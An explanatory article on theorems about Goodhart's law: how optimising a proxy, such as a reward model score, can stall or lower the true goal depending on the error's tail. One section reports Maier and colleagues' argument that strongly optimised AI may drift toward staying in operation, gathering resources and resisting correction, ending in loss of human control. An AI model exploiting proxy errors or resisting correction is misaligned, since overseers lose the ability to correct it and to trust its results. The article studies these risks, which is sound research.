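# Mathematical results on Goodhart's law and the case for limiting how strongly AI systems are optimised

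## What does it mean to optimise a proxy, and what argument is built on it?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The law comes from monetary economics, and people now also cite it in education, health care and science policy, wherever someone rewards a number in the hope of getting what it is meant to measure. It applies to artificial intelligence because developers have no formula for what they want from an AI system, so they train the system to increase a proxy, which is something they can compute instead, such as a score that another model assigns. In recent years, several researchers have proved theorems about what happens to the thing people want when someone optimises a proxy for it very strongly. Some use those theorems to argue that developers of general-purpose AI (systems that handle a wide range of tasks) should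 limit how strongly they optimise.

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the sentence now known as Goodhart's law. According to *Lifetime achievement*, a profile in the trade journal Central Banking, he and Andrew Crockett had tried in the early 1970s to show that the demand for money was predictable, but the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973 undid the attempt. In *Problems of monetary management*, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975, he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. Goodhart later said, in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

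The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Strathern.

Both wordings are loose. A measure that is no longer good may be merely useless, or following it may do damage. Much of the mathematics is about distinguishing these two outcomes.

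### Goal, proxy and baseline

Suppose a university wants to hire good scientists. Nobody has a formula for being a good scientist, so the hiring committee looks at citation counts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses citations to illustrate its set-up. G is the goal, the quantity people want to be high, and M is the proxy, the measurable score that stands in for it. The discrepancy ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the proxy minus the goal, so M = G + ξ. Suppose six people apply, with the following invented scores, all on one scale.

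| Applicant | Quality (G) | Discrepancy (ξ) | Citations (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| D | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| E | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| F | 4 | +6 | 10 |

The base distribution is the set of options and their probabilities before anyone uses the proxy to choose among them. Here it is the applicant pool, with each applicant equally likely. A committee that chose at random would get an average quality of 5, which is the baseline. Citations look like a tolerable guide here because their errors cancel out over the pool and they correlate weakly but positively with quality (0.29).

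If the committee keeps the three most-cited applicants, D, E and F, average quality rises to 6.3. If it keeps the top two, the average falls to 6. If it hires only the most-cited applicant, it gets F, whose quality of 4 is below the average from drawing lots. The selection fraction α is the share of applicants the committee keeps, so a smaller α means stronger optimisation. The breaking point is the amount of optimisation beyond which further gains in the proxy lower the goal, and in this pool it is at α = 1/2. Among the three applicants kept at that point, the correlation between citations and quality is −0.91.

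Strict selection here ends in a fall below baseline, meaning that the average goal is lower than it would be with no optimisation. A milder failure is a return to baseline, in which the average goal rises at first but falls back to its starting level under strong optimisation.

In AI, the options may be single answers or whole trained models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow the base distribution to consist of neural networks that have already been trained for some 100,000 steps. "No optimisation" then means no further optimisation from that starting point, so a system at baseline may already be quite capable.

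### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Applicant F might have gained those six surplus points in several ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such mechanisms into four types, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest scores on an imperfect proxy selects for noise as well as real merit, because both can raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal somewhere in the extremes.

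In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an instrument that under-reads wind speeds above those its designers allowed for. Someone who has learned to predict storm damage from its readings will mispredict the damage from the worst storms. The relation may also fail because someone fitted too simple a curve, which is accurate enough over the ordinary range but badly wrong outside it. *Embedded Agency* compares the extremal case to extrapolation and the regressional case to interpolation, and says extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

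Causal Goodhart occurs when optimising changes the system. For example, a planner might use a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds to build windmills where the wind is strongest, but a dense enough cluster of windmills would slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

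Manheim and Garrabrant present their paper as an attempt to categorise these failures. They give a small equation for many of the cases, but they do not prove how large an effect will be or at what point it begins, and they note that the variants often occur together. The division helps show which failures a given theorem can cover. A theorem about picking from a fixed pool can apply to regressional and extremal failures, because the pool does not change during selection, whereas causal and adversarial failures require someone to act on the world.

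### Two models of optimisation

The theorems replace the many things that people do to raise a score with one of two simplified procedures.

The simpler procedure is selection, as in the hiring example, which ranks the options by proxy score and keeps the top fraction α. El-Mhamdi and Hoang track the average value of the goal among the options kept, and the correlation ρ_α between proxy and goal among those same options, as α shrinks towards zero. Practitioners use a closely related method called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Developers train the reward model on human or AI judgements of which outputs are better, then use its scores as the proxy.

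The second procedure describes training. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next word-piece. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for tuning language models, developers start from a base policy π₀ and search for a new policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

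average of M under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The first term favours high proxy scores. The second penalises moving away from the base policy, and β sets the penalty's weight, so a small β means strong optimisation. Developers add the penalty because they trust the reward model only on outputs similar to those it was trained on.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same options,

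KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all options x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

and the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If a base model gives answers A and B half the time each, and training shifts it to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Rare options behave in a way that matters for the theorems. To turn an answer that the base model gives once in 1,000 times into a certainty costs ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats. To raise the same answer to once in 100 times costs only 0.014 nats. If that one answer happens to have an enormous proxy score, the penalty hardly stands in its way.

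Selection also creates KL divergence from the original distribution. Keeping the top fraction α multiplies the probability of each item kept by 1/α, so the divergence is ln(1/α): 0.69 nats for the top half and 4.6 for the top 1%. For best-of-n sampling, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest n tested.

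Gao and colleagues use KL divergence, measured in nats, to gauge the amount of optimisation within a single method, but advise against using it to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both when improving the model and when making it worse. They point out that a policy can move far from its base in directions unrelated to the reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

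The example of the six applicants shows the same thing. For a fixed pool, the best trade-off between proxy score and the KL penalty comes from multiplying each base probability by e^(M/β) and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 2.4, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, the same as for keeping the top half. But this method puts two thirds of the probability on applicant F and lowers average quality to 4.8, which is below baseline, whereas keeping the top half raised it to 6.3.

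Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed both procedures in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and found that the outcome of each depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the centre. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. In symbols, a random variable ξ has a heavy tail if, for every positive t, e^(tx) × P(ξ > x) grows without limit as x increases.

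For example, suppose one kind of error exceeds x with probability e^(−x). It exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million, so doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 makes exceeding it about 22,000 times rarer. Suppose another kind follows a power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ (for x above 1). It exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws and 20 once in 8,000, and doubling the threshold always makes exceeding it only eight times rarer. The exponential counts as light-tailed, since the test fails for t = 1/2. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has an even lighter tail.

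This matters because M is a sum, so a very high M can come from a high G or a high ξ. Suppose both follow bell curves of the same width around zero. A total of 10 then most likely consists of 5 from each, so selecting for a high proxy also yields a good deal of the goal. But when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one extreme value usually accounts for nearly all of it. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal has a light one, that extreme value will nearly always be an error. Applicant F is a simplified example of this, with one huge overestimate in a pool of small underestimates.

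Strictly speaking, the scores of a language model's outputs cannot be heavy-tailed. The outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them and their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well over their range.

### The argument for a limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies this mathematics to general-purpose AI. It argues that training never meets its objective exactly, because a model of finite size cannot represent the ideal solution, a finite set of examples misrepresents the world, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution available to it. The objective also never captures what developers intend, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and may be inconsistent. Both shortfalls leave a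 discrepancy between proxy and goal, and the theorems establish that some kinds of discrepancy become harmful under strong optimisation. Nobody can tell in advance which kind a given system has or where its breaking point lies, because that would require knowing the tail of ξ, and therefore G, which nobody can write down. For systems that act with growing independence, Maier and colleagues expect optimisation to favour staying in operation, gaining resources and resisting correction, since these are useful for almost any objective, and they expect the process to end in an irreversible loss of human control. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, which they could do by ending training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

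The chain of argument is new, but Maier and Maier say in a summary on the forum LessWrong that the paper builds it from "existing mathematical results". Maier and colleagues cite work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, as their main mathematical basis. They list *Consequences of Misaligned AI* by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among related formal work. They acknowledge that the results they rely on hold for specific families of distributions. Their claim that the harmful outcome is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI is a judgement, not a deduction.

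### Labels that clash

The four groups share the words "weak", "benign", "strong" and "catastrophic", but mean different things by them.

| | Weak | Benign | Strong | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Among top options, proxy and goal have a correlation near zero; more optimisation is useless | No such label | That correlation is negative; more optimisation does harm | Their label is "infinite": the average goal falls without bound |
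| Majka and El-Mhamdi | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | The correlation goes to zero, yet the average goal still rises to its maximum | The average goal goes to its minimum | No such label |
| Maier and colleagues | The correlation falls to zero; optimisation becomes useless | Optimisation stays useful, because the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy | The correlation is negative and the average goal falls with more optimisation | A strong case in which the average goal falls without bound |
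| Kwa and colleagues | No such label | No such label | No such label | The proxy score grows as high as one likes while the goal gets no higher than the base model's |

The same outcome can therefore have three names. When the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy is independent and heavy-tailed, the average value of the goal typically returns to baseline as selection becomes ever stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call such a case "strong" because the correlation turns negative along the way. Majka and El-Mhamdi, summarising the same earlier results, list it as "weak", and Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic".

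Read literally, Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions make every strong case also a weak one, since an average that falls to the minimum also stays short of the maximum. When the goal has a heavy tail and the discrepancy a light one, they use the term "no Goodhart", while Maier and colleagues use "benign Goodhart". Symbols also vary between papers. Kwa and colleagues write U for the proxy, V for the goal and X for the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi use M = G + ξ, except in one line that has G = M + ξ, which is evidently a slip.

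Of the conflicting terms, "catastrophic" is the most likely to mislead. Kwa and colleagues call Goodhart catastrophic when a trained language model does no better on the goal than the base model it started from. Maier and colleagues use the word to mean that the average value of the goal has no lower bound.

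## What happens when the proxy's errors are random and rarely large?

Regressional Goodhart needs only a noisy measurement, such as an exam mark that reflects what a student knows plus some luck with the questions. Suppose the discrepancy ξ has a light tail and is independent of the goal, so that knowing how good an option is doesn't help predict the error in its score. Manheim and Garrabrant model this in one line, with normally distributed noise. They observe that the goal will predictably be smaller than a high score suggests, but options with high scores still do better on the goal than the rest.

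### The normal case

Suppose the goal and the error both follow bell curves with mean 0, where the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance ε². A small ε means an accurate proxy, and the correlation between proxy and goal over the whole pool is 1/√(1 + ε²).

What does a score of m imply about the goal? If the goal is g, the error must be m − g. The relative probability of each g is therefore the density of that goal times the density of that error:

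e^(−g²/2) × e^(−(m − g)²/(2ε²))

Completing the square in g turns this product into a constant times

e^(−(1 + ε²) × (g − m/(1 + ε²))² / (2ε²)),

which is another bell curve, centred on m/(1 + ε²). So the expected goal at proxy score m is m/(1 + ε²). The score overstates the goal by a fixed proportion, yet every extra point of score still adds to the expected goal.

With ε = 1, the error varies as much as the goal does, and the correlation between score and goal is 0.71. On average, half of any score is error. The table shows how scores and goals change as selection becomes stricter, both in units of the goal's standard deviation.

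| Share kept (α) | Average proxy score | Average goal | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

Stronger selection never lowers the average value of the goal, but the gains get smaller and smaller. Going from the top 1% to the top one in a million means searching through 10,000 times as many options for each one kept, and it raises the average by about 1.6 standard deviations. The effort of searching may be a good reason to stop.

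### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between score and result the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They suspected that this helps explain why decision makers are sceptical of such analyses.

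If three projects are all worth exactly zero and each is estimated with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With 30 such projects, the gap grows to about 2. The gap shrinks when the projects' true values differ, because the best project then often has the highest estimate. If the true values lie one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best of three projects 73% of the time and the expected gap is 0.54. That last figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. They had originally printed 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, so the gap shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested.

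Disappointment of this kind means that the result falls short of the estimate, not that it is worse than the baseline. In the example with three worthless projects, an analyst who picks the project with the highest estimate does no worse than one who picks at random.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, meaning a view of how values are spread before seeing any estimates, and pulls each estimate towards the prior's mean, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. In the normal case this means replacing m with m/(1 + ε²), which removes the expected disappointment. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a paper with much the same analysis that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's.

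If all the estimates are equally noisy, this shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, so the analyst makes the same choice but expects less from it. Unequal noise can change the choice. Suppose the prior is again a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Option A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and option B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5. The adjusted scores are 0.75 for A and 1.33 for B, so B is the better choice. An analyst who switches to B is still maximising a proxy, but the adjusted score is a better proxy than the raw one.

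Companies run online experiments to test many changes to a product on random samples of users, then launch the changes that seem to work best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, point out that estimates of the launched changes' effects are often too high and that the confidence intervals for these estimates are invalid. They too propose a form of shrinkage.

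### A vanishing correlation and a rising goal

The last column of the table looks like bad news. Among the top one in a million, the proxy hardly distinguishes better options from worse ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove, as their Theorem 2, that this correlation goes all the way to zero. For normal goal and error, as α tends to zero,

ρ_α ~ 1 / (ε × √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, so the formula is accurate only for very small α. With ε = 1 and the top 1%, it gives 0.44, while the exact value is 0.30.

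The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so selection would have to reach roughly one in 10²⁴ to halve the correlation of 0.19 found at one in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that the proxy remains informative as long as α is above about e^(−1/(2ε²)). For an accurate proxy with ε = 0.1, that allows selection down to about one in 5 × 10²¹, where the correlation is still about 0.7.

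The correlation between score and goal can vanish within the selected group while the goal keeps rising. Correlation measures how well differences in score within a group predict differences in the goal within that group, and strict selection leaves a group whose scores are nearly alike. With ε = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 in the full pool but only 0.44 among the top 1%. At any given score, the goal still varies with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is large compared with the effect of the remaining differences in score. The goal keeps rising because stricter selection picks higher scores, and each extra point of score still adds half a point to the goal on average, at the top of the range as in the middle.

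Random errors still make the selection worse. If a committee could select on the goal itself, its top 1% would average 2.67 instead of 1.88. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post on how the shape of the error affects the outcome, cites an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart*, for this effect. The options with the most extreme scores are generally not the ones with the most extreme values of the goal, though they are still far better than average.

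Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign". They prove that, for normal variables, the correlation between proxy and goal vanishes while the goal rises, including in some cases where error and goal correlate. For independent errors, their formula for the average goal reduces to m/(1 + ε²) once the cut-off m is high. Their lemma assumes that the goal varies more than the error, but that condition is unnecessary with independent errors. The slope 1/(1 + ε²) is positive however large ε is, so a bad proxy only slows progress. With ε = 10, the top one in a million averages about half a standard deviation above baseline.

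### Exponential errors and the plateau

The goal can stop rising if the error's tail is a little heavier. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 1, the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. The error therefore exceeds x with probability e^(−λx) and averages 1/λ.

Suppose a committee keeps everything that scores at least m, where m is 1 or more. An option with goal g gets through if its error is at least m − g, which has probability

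e^(−λ(m − g)) = e^(−λm) × e^(λg).

The threshold appears only in the factor e^(−λm), which is the same for every option. Raising m therefore removes the same fraction of good and bad options, and the group gets smaller without changing its composition. The correlation between proxy and goal within it is exactly zero, and the average goal stays at

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

With small errors (λ = 10, overall correlation 0.94), the plateau is at 0.90 and begins when the committee keeps the top 10%. With large errors (λ = 1, overall correlation 0.28), the plateau is at 0.58, not much above the baseline of 0.5, and begins when the committee keeps the top 63%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also state the result in terms of ε, but their conversion has a factor of √12 on the wrong side, so the version in λ is the one to use.

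Removing the goal's upper limit of 1 does not necessarily remove the plateau. If G follows the standard bell curve and the error is exponential with λ = 1, the average goal approaches 1 but never exceeds it as selection gets stricter. The overall correlation is 0.71, the same as in the table above, so the difference comes from the error's tail alone.

On the plateau, further optimisation neither helps nor harms. The practical danger is that the proxy keeps rising, so someone who watches only the score will think progress is continuing.

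### Errors rarer than any exponential

Kwa and colleagues show which errors avoid the plateau. Their Theorem 6 assumes that ξ is independent of G and that

P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

The condition means that an error that is already huge is very unlikely to be even one unit larger. For the standard normal distribution, the ratio is 0.14 at t = 1 and 0.003 at t = 5. For an exponential error with λ = 1, the ratio is 0.37 for every t, so the condition fails. For power-law errors, the ratio tends to 1 and the outcome is much worse. If the condition holds, and the goal has a finite average and no upper limit, then the expected goal among options with M > t grows without limit as t increases.

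The proof compares options whose goal value is below c with those whose goal value is above c + 1, for any level c. An option in the first group needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold, while one in the second group can pass with an error one unit smaller. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one, so options below c become a vanishing share of those that pass, and the average goal value of the passing options eventually exceeds c. Because this holds for every c, that average grows without limit as t rises.

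Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection with n from 1 to 65,536, running 100 trials at each value of n. The goal had twice the standard deviation of the error. When the errors were normally distributed, the average goal value rose steadily with n, consistent with the theorem.

A theorem about the limit does not by itself rule out a drop in the average goal under weaker selection. Suppose a faulty gauge adds about 10 to half of its readings, chosen at random, and the goal follows the standard bell curve. Keeping the top 75% of readings raises the average goal to 0.27, but keeping the top half leaves only the faulty readings, and the average falls back to 0. Stricter selection then keeps only the highest faulty readings and raises the average again, to 2.4 for the top 1%. Normal and exponential errors cannot produce such a dip because the logarithms of their densities are concave,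 which rules out a second bump. With such errors, the expected goal never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of the goal.

Training with a KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. The best policy multiplies each base probability by e^(M/β), which splits into e^(G/β) × e^(ξ/β). Since ξ is independent of G, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the goal, which is the same as if developers had trained on G itself with the same β. The noise only adds KL divergence. In the normal example with ε = 1, the average goal is 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β² nats, twice what it would be if developers had trained on G. Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that the goal grows without limit as β shrinks. They state this for all light-tailed errors, but exponential errors need an exception. Once β is no larger than the average error 1/λ, no best policy exists, because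 a policy can always gain more from rare, enormous errors than it loses to the penalty.

### Why noise alone rarely does harm

Someone who knows that the errors are independent and normal should discount the scores and keep optimising for as long as the search is worth the effort. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives similar advice for light-tailed errors: "you can go full speed ahead". An argument for limiting optimisation therefore has to depend on some other kind of error.

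The alignment researcher John Wentworth came to a similar view in the forum post *Constructing Goodhart*. He found it surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising an almost-right objective is worse than not optimising at all. If the proxy is the objective plus a random function, more optimisation still improves the objective on average under a wide range of assumptions. He quotes John Maxwell, another forum contributor, who wrote that with unrelated noise of roughly constant size "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy".

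The weak point is the assumption that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the true value. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that real proxies go wrong because they behave differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. An error like that depends on what is being optimised, so it doesn't behave like independent noise.

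An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the error being independent of the goal. The goal has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is unbiased at every level of the goal and the error is never heavy-tailed. Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors. The average goal is about 0.74 among the top 37% of options by proxy score, and about 0.32 among the top 2%. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but this appears to be a mistake. With normal errors, the highest scores increasingly come from options whose goal value is near 1, so the limit works out at 1. Either way, the average goal no longer grows without bound, and stricter selection lowers it over a long range.

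Wentworth's example of harm relies on trade-offs instead of random noise. He uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that managers judged by the number of nails produced. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails, and a smaller mould raises the number by reducing the size. From a random starting point this might do no harm, since the mould could just as well be too big. But Wentworth expects real factories to have made all the easy improvements already, so they can raise one quantity only by lowering another. Making more nails may still add value for a while if the factory had put too much emphasis on quality. If the managers keep pushing for more nails, they get huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

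## What happens when very large errors are common?

Suppose the proxy's errors are still independent of the goal but have a heavy tail. Moderate selection still works, but its gains gradually disappear as selection becomes stricter.

### Good and bad options

In a simple example, half the options are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). The error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1, so it is never less than 1. Bad options therefore score at least 1, and good ones at least 2.

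Someone keeps every option that scores above a threshold t. A bad option gets through if its error exceeds t, while a good one needs an error of only t − 1. For t of 2 or more, the odds that a selected option is good are therefore

(1/(t − 1)³) / (1/t³) = (t/(t − 1))³.

The odds that an option is good are 8 to 1 if it scores above 2, 1.37 to 1 if it scores above 10, and 1.03 to 1 if it scores above 100. Being good adds only one point to the score, which matters less as the threshold rises. To score above 100, a good option needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 100. Errors above 99 are only 3% more common than errors above 100, so a score that high is almost no evidence that the option is good.

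The table compares this error with an exponential one, which exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and a standard normal one. All three have a standard deviation close to 1.

| Threshold | Share kept with the 1/x³ error | Chance of a good option, 1/x³ error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
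| 100 | one in a million | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

With the exponential error, one extra point multiplies an option's chance of getting through by e at every threshold, which gives the plateau described earlier. With the normal error, the multiplier grows as the threshold rises, and the selected options are eventually almost all good. With the power-law error, the results go from the best of the three to the worst as the threshold rises.

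With the power-law error, raising the threshold removes only bad options until it reaches 2, where the selector keeps 56% of the options. Above 2, raising the threshold removes good options at a faster rate than bad ones.

This happens because bad options that pass the threshold t exceed it by more on average, even though good options need a smaller error to pass. With this error, the errors above any level x average 1.5x, so a bad option that passes scores 1.5t on average. A good option that passes has an average error of 1.5(t − 1), and its extra point brings its average score to 1.5t − 0.5. Among the selected options, the bad ones therefore score half a point higher on average, and the correlation between proxy and goal is negative. With the exponential error, both kinds exceed the threshold by one point on average, and the correlation is zero.

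Someone who knew all this would not choose the highest-scoring options, because an option that scores just over 2 is good with probability 0.94, while one that scores 10 is good with probability only 0.60. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse therefore reverses the ranking of all scores above 2, whereas it leaves the ranking unchanged when errors are normal and of equal size. But applying the correction requires knowing the shape of the error's tail.

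### A bounded goal and a power-law error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more general version. In their Theorem 3, the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(β − 1) for x above a minimum η. A smaller β means a thicker tail. They require β > 3, so that the error has a finite variance, and exclude β = 4 for technical reasons. (The two-valued example has the tail that belongs to β = 4, and the average goal behaves normally there.) As before, ε is the error's standard deviation divided by the goal's. As α tends to zero,

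ρ_α ~ −α^(1/(β − 1)) / ((β − 2) × ε).

The printed formula has an extra √12 in the denominator because it uses 1 as the variance of this goal instead of 1/12. With or without the extra factor, the correlation among the selected options is negative and shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter.

The proof also gives the average goal. At a high threshold m it is approximately

1/2 + (β − 1)/(12m),

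so it comes back down to the baseline of 1/2 and stays slightly above it. In terms of the share kept, the remaining gain shrinks in proportion to α^(1/(β − 1)). With β = 4, selection has to become 8 times stricter to halve the gain. With β = 11 it has to become about 1,000 times stricter. This is the pattern that Majka and El-Mhamdi have in mind when they summarise the independent case as getting worse with the thickness of the tail.

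The correlation is certainly negative at every threshold of at least 1 + η, because the overshoot argument applies to all of them. Theorem 4 covers the threshold of exactly 1 + η when the proxy is very accurate. As ε tends to zero, the share kept at that threshold is proportional to ε, and the correlation tends to −1/(β − 2) if β is above 4, or to −√((β − 3)/(2(β − 2))) if β is between 3 and 4. The most negative limit is −1/2, for β close to 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that the correlation is clearly negative when α lies between roughly ε and ε^(β − 1). With still stricter selection, it stays negative but weakens.

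A proxy can therefore have a correlation of almost 1 with the goal over the whole pool but −1/2 among the options it selects. At the threshold in Theorem 4, the selected options are still nearly all excellent, because their average goal is about 1 − η/(β − 3) and η is tiny when the proxy is accurate. The negative correlation is a sign that the average has started to fall, but most of the fall happens under stronger selection.

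### When the goal has a heavy tail too

Some goals can also take extreme values. A few start-ups return thousands of times what investors put in, and someone who selects on a noisy forecast might be picking either a real success or a huge forecasting error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 5 assumes that the goal exceeds x with probability 1/x^(γ − 1) for x above 1, and that the error follows a power law with exponent β as before. If the goal has the thicker tail (γ < β), the correlation among the selected options tends to 1, and the proxy gets better the harder anyone optimises it. If the error has the thicker tail (γ > β), the theorem gives a negative correlation that tends to zero.

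The second half needs a correction, because the proof establishes a negative correlation only when γ is greater than β + 1. When γ and β differ by less than 1, the constant in the theorem changes sign, which makes the correlation positive, and the average goal grows without limit under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and the goal exceeds x with probability 1/x^3.5, a slightly thinner tail. Among options scoring above 100, about 91% do so because of a huge error. The other 9% have goal values averaging about 140, which raises the overall average goal value to about 14, ten times the baseline of 1.4. If the goal's tail is 1/x⁵ instead, only about one selected option in 10,000 scores that highly because of its goal value, and the average is 1.27 against a baseline of 1.25. For the average to return to baseline, the error's tail must be thicker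 than the goal's by more than one power of x.

Even when the error eventually makes selection harmful, this may happen only under very strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case with β = 3.5, γ = 7 and ε = 1/256, in which the harm begins only when selection reaches about one in 4 million.

### The general theorem

Kwa and colleagues prove the return to baseline without assuming particular formulas for the two distributions. Their Theorem 5 has four conditions:

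- The error ξ is independent of the goal G.
- G has a finite average.
- ξ is subexponential, meaning that if ξ₁ and ξ₂ are two independent errors of this kind, then P(ξ₁ + ξ₂ > x) / P(ξ > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- For some p > 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

The average goal among options with M ≥ t then tends to the baseline as t grows.

The third condition makes precise the idea that a very large sum comes from one extreme value. Two errors give two chances of a single huge one, so if the ratio tends to exactly 2, no other way of reaching a high total matters. Being subexponential is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, but the common heavy-tailed distributions are subexponential, including power laws, the log-normal distribution and distributions with tails like e^(−√x). The fourth condition is the requirement about powers of x from the start-up example. A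 lighter tail for the goal, which is the case p = 0, would not be enough. An option whose goal value is near t adds about t to the total, so such options have to be rarer than huge errors by more than a factor of t.

The proof splits the options by their goal value, using a boundary h that grows with t, but much more slowly.

1. Goal values below −h are rare to begin with, and selection makes them no more common, since such options need an even larger error than the rest.
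2. Goal values between −h and h cover nearly all options. For these, the chance of getting through is almost the same whatever the goal. With the 1/x³ error and t = 10,000, for example, h could be 100, and an option with a goal value of 100 is only 3% more likely to get through than one with a goal value of 0. Selection leaves the distribution of the goal in this range practically unchanged.
3. Goal values between h and t − h require the goal and the error both to be fairly large. The third and fourth conditions together make that much less likely than a single huge error.
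4. Goal values above t − h could get through almost unaided, but the fourth condition makes them too rare to affect the average.

Only the options in the second range matter in the limit, and their average is the baseline.

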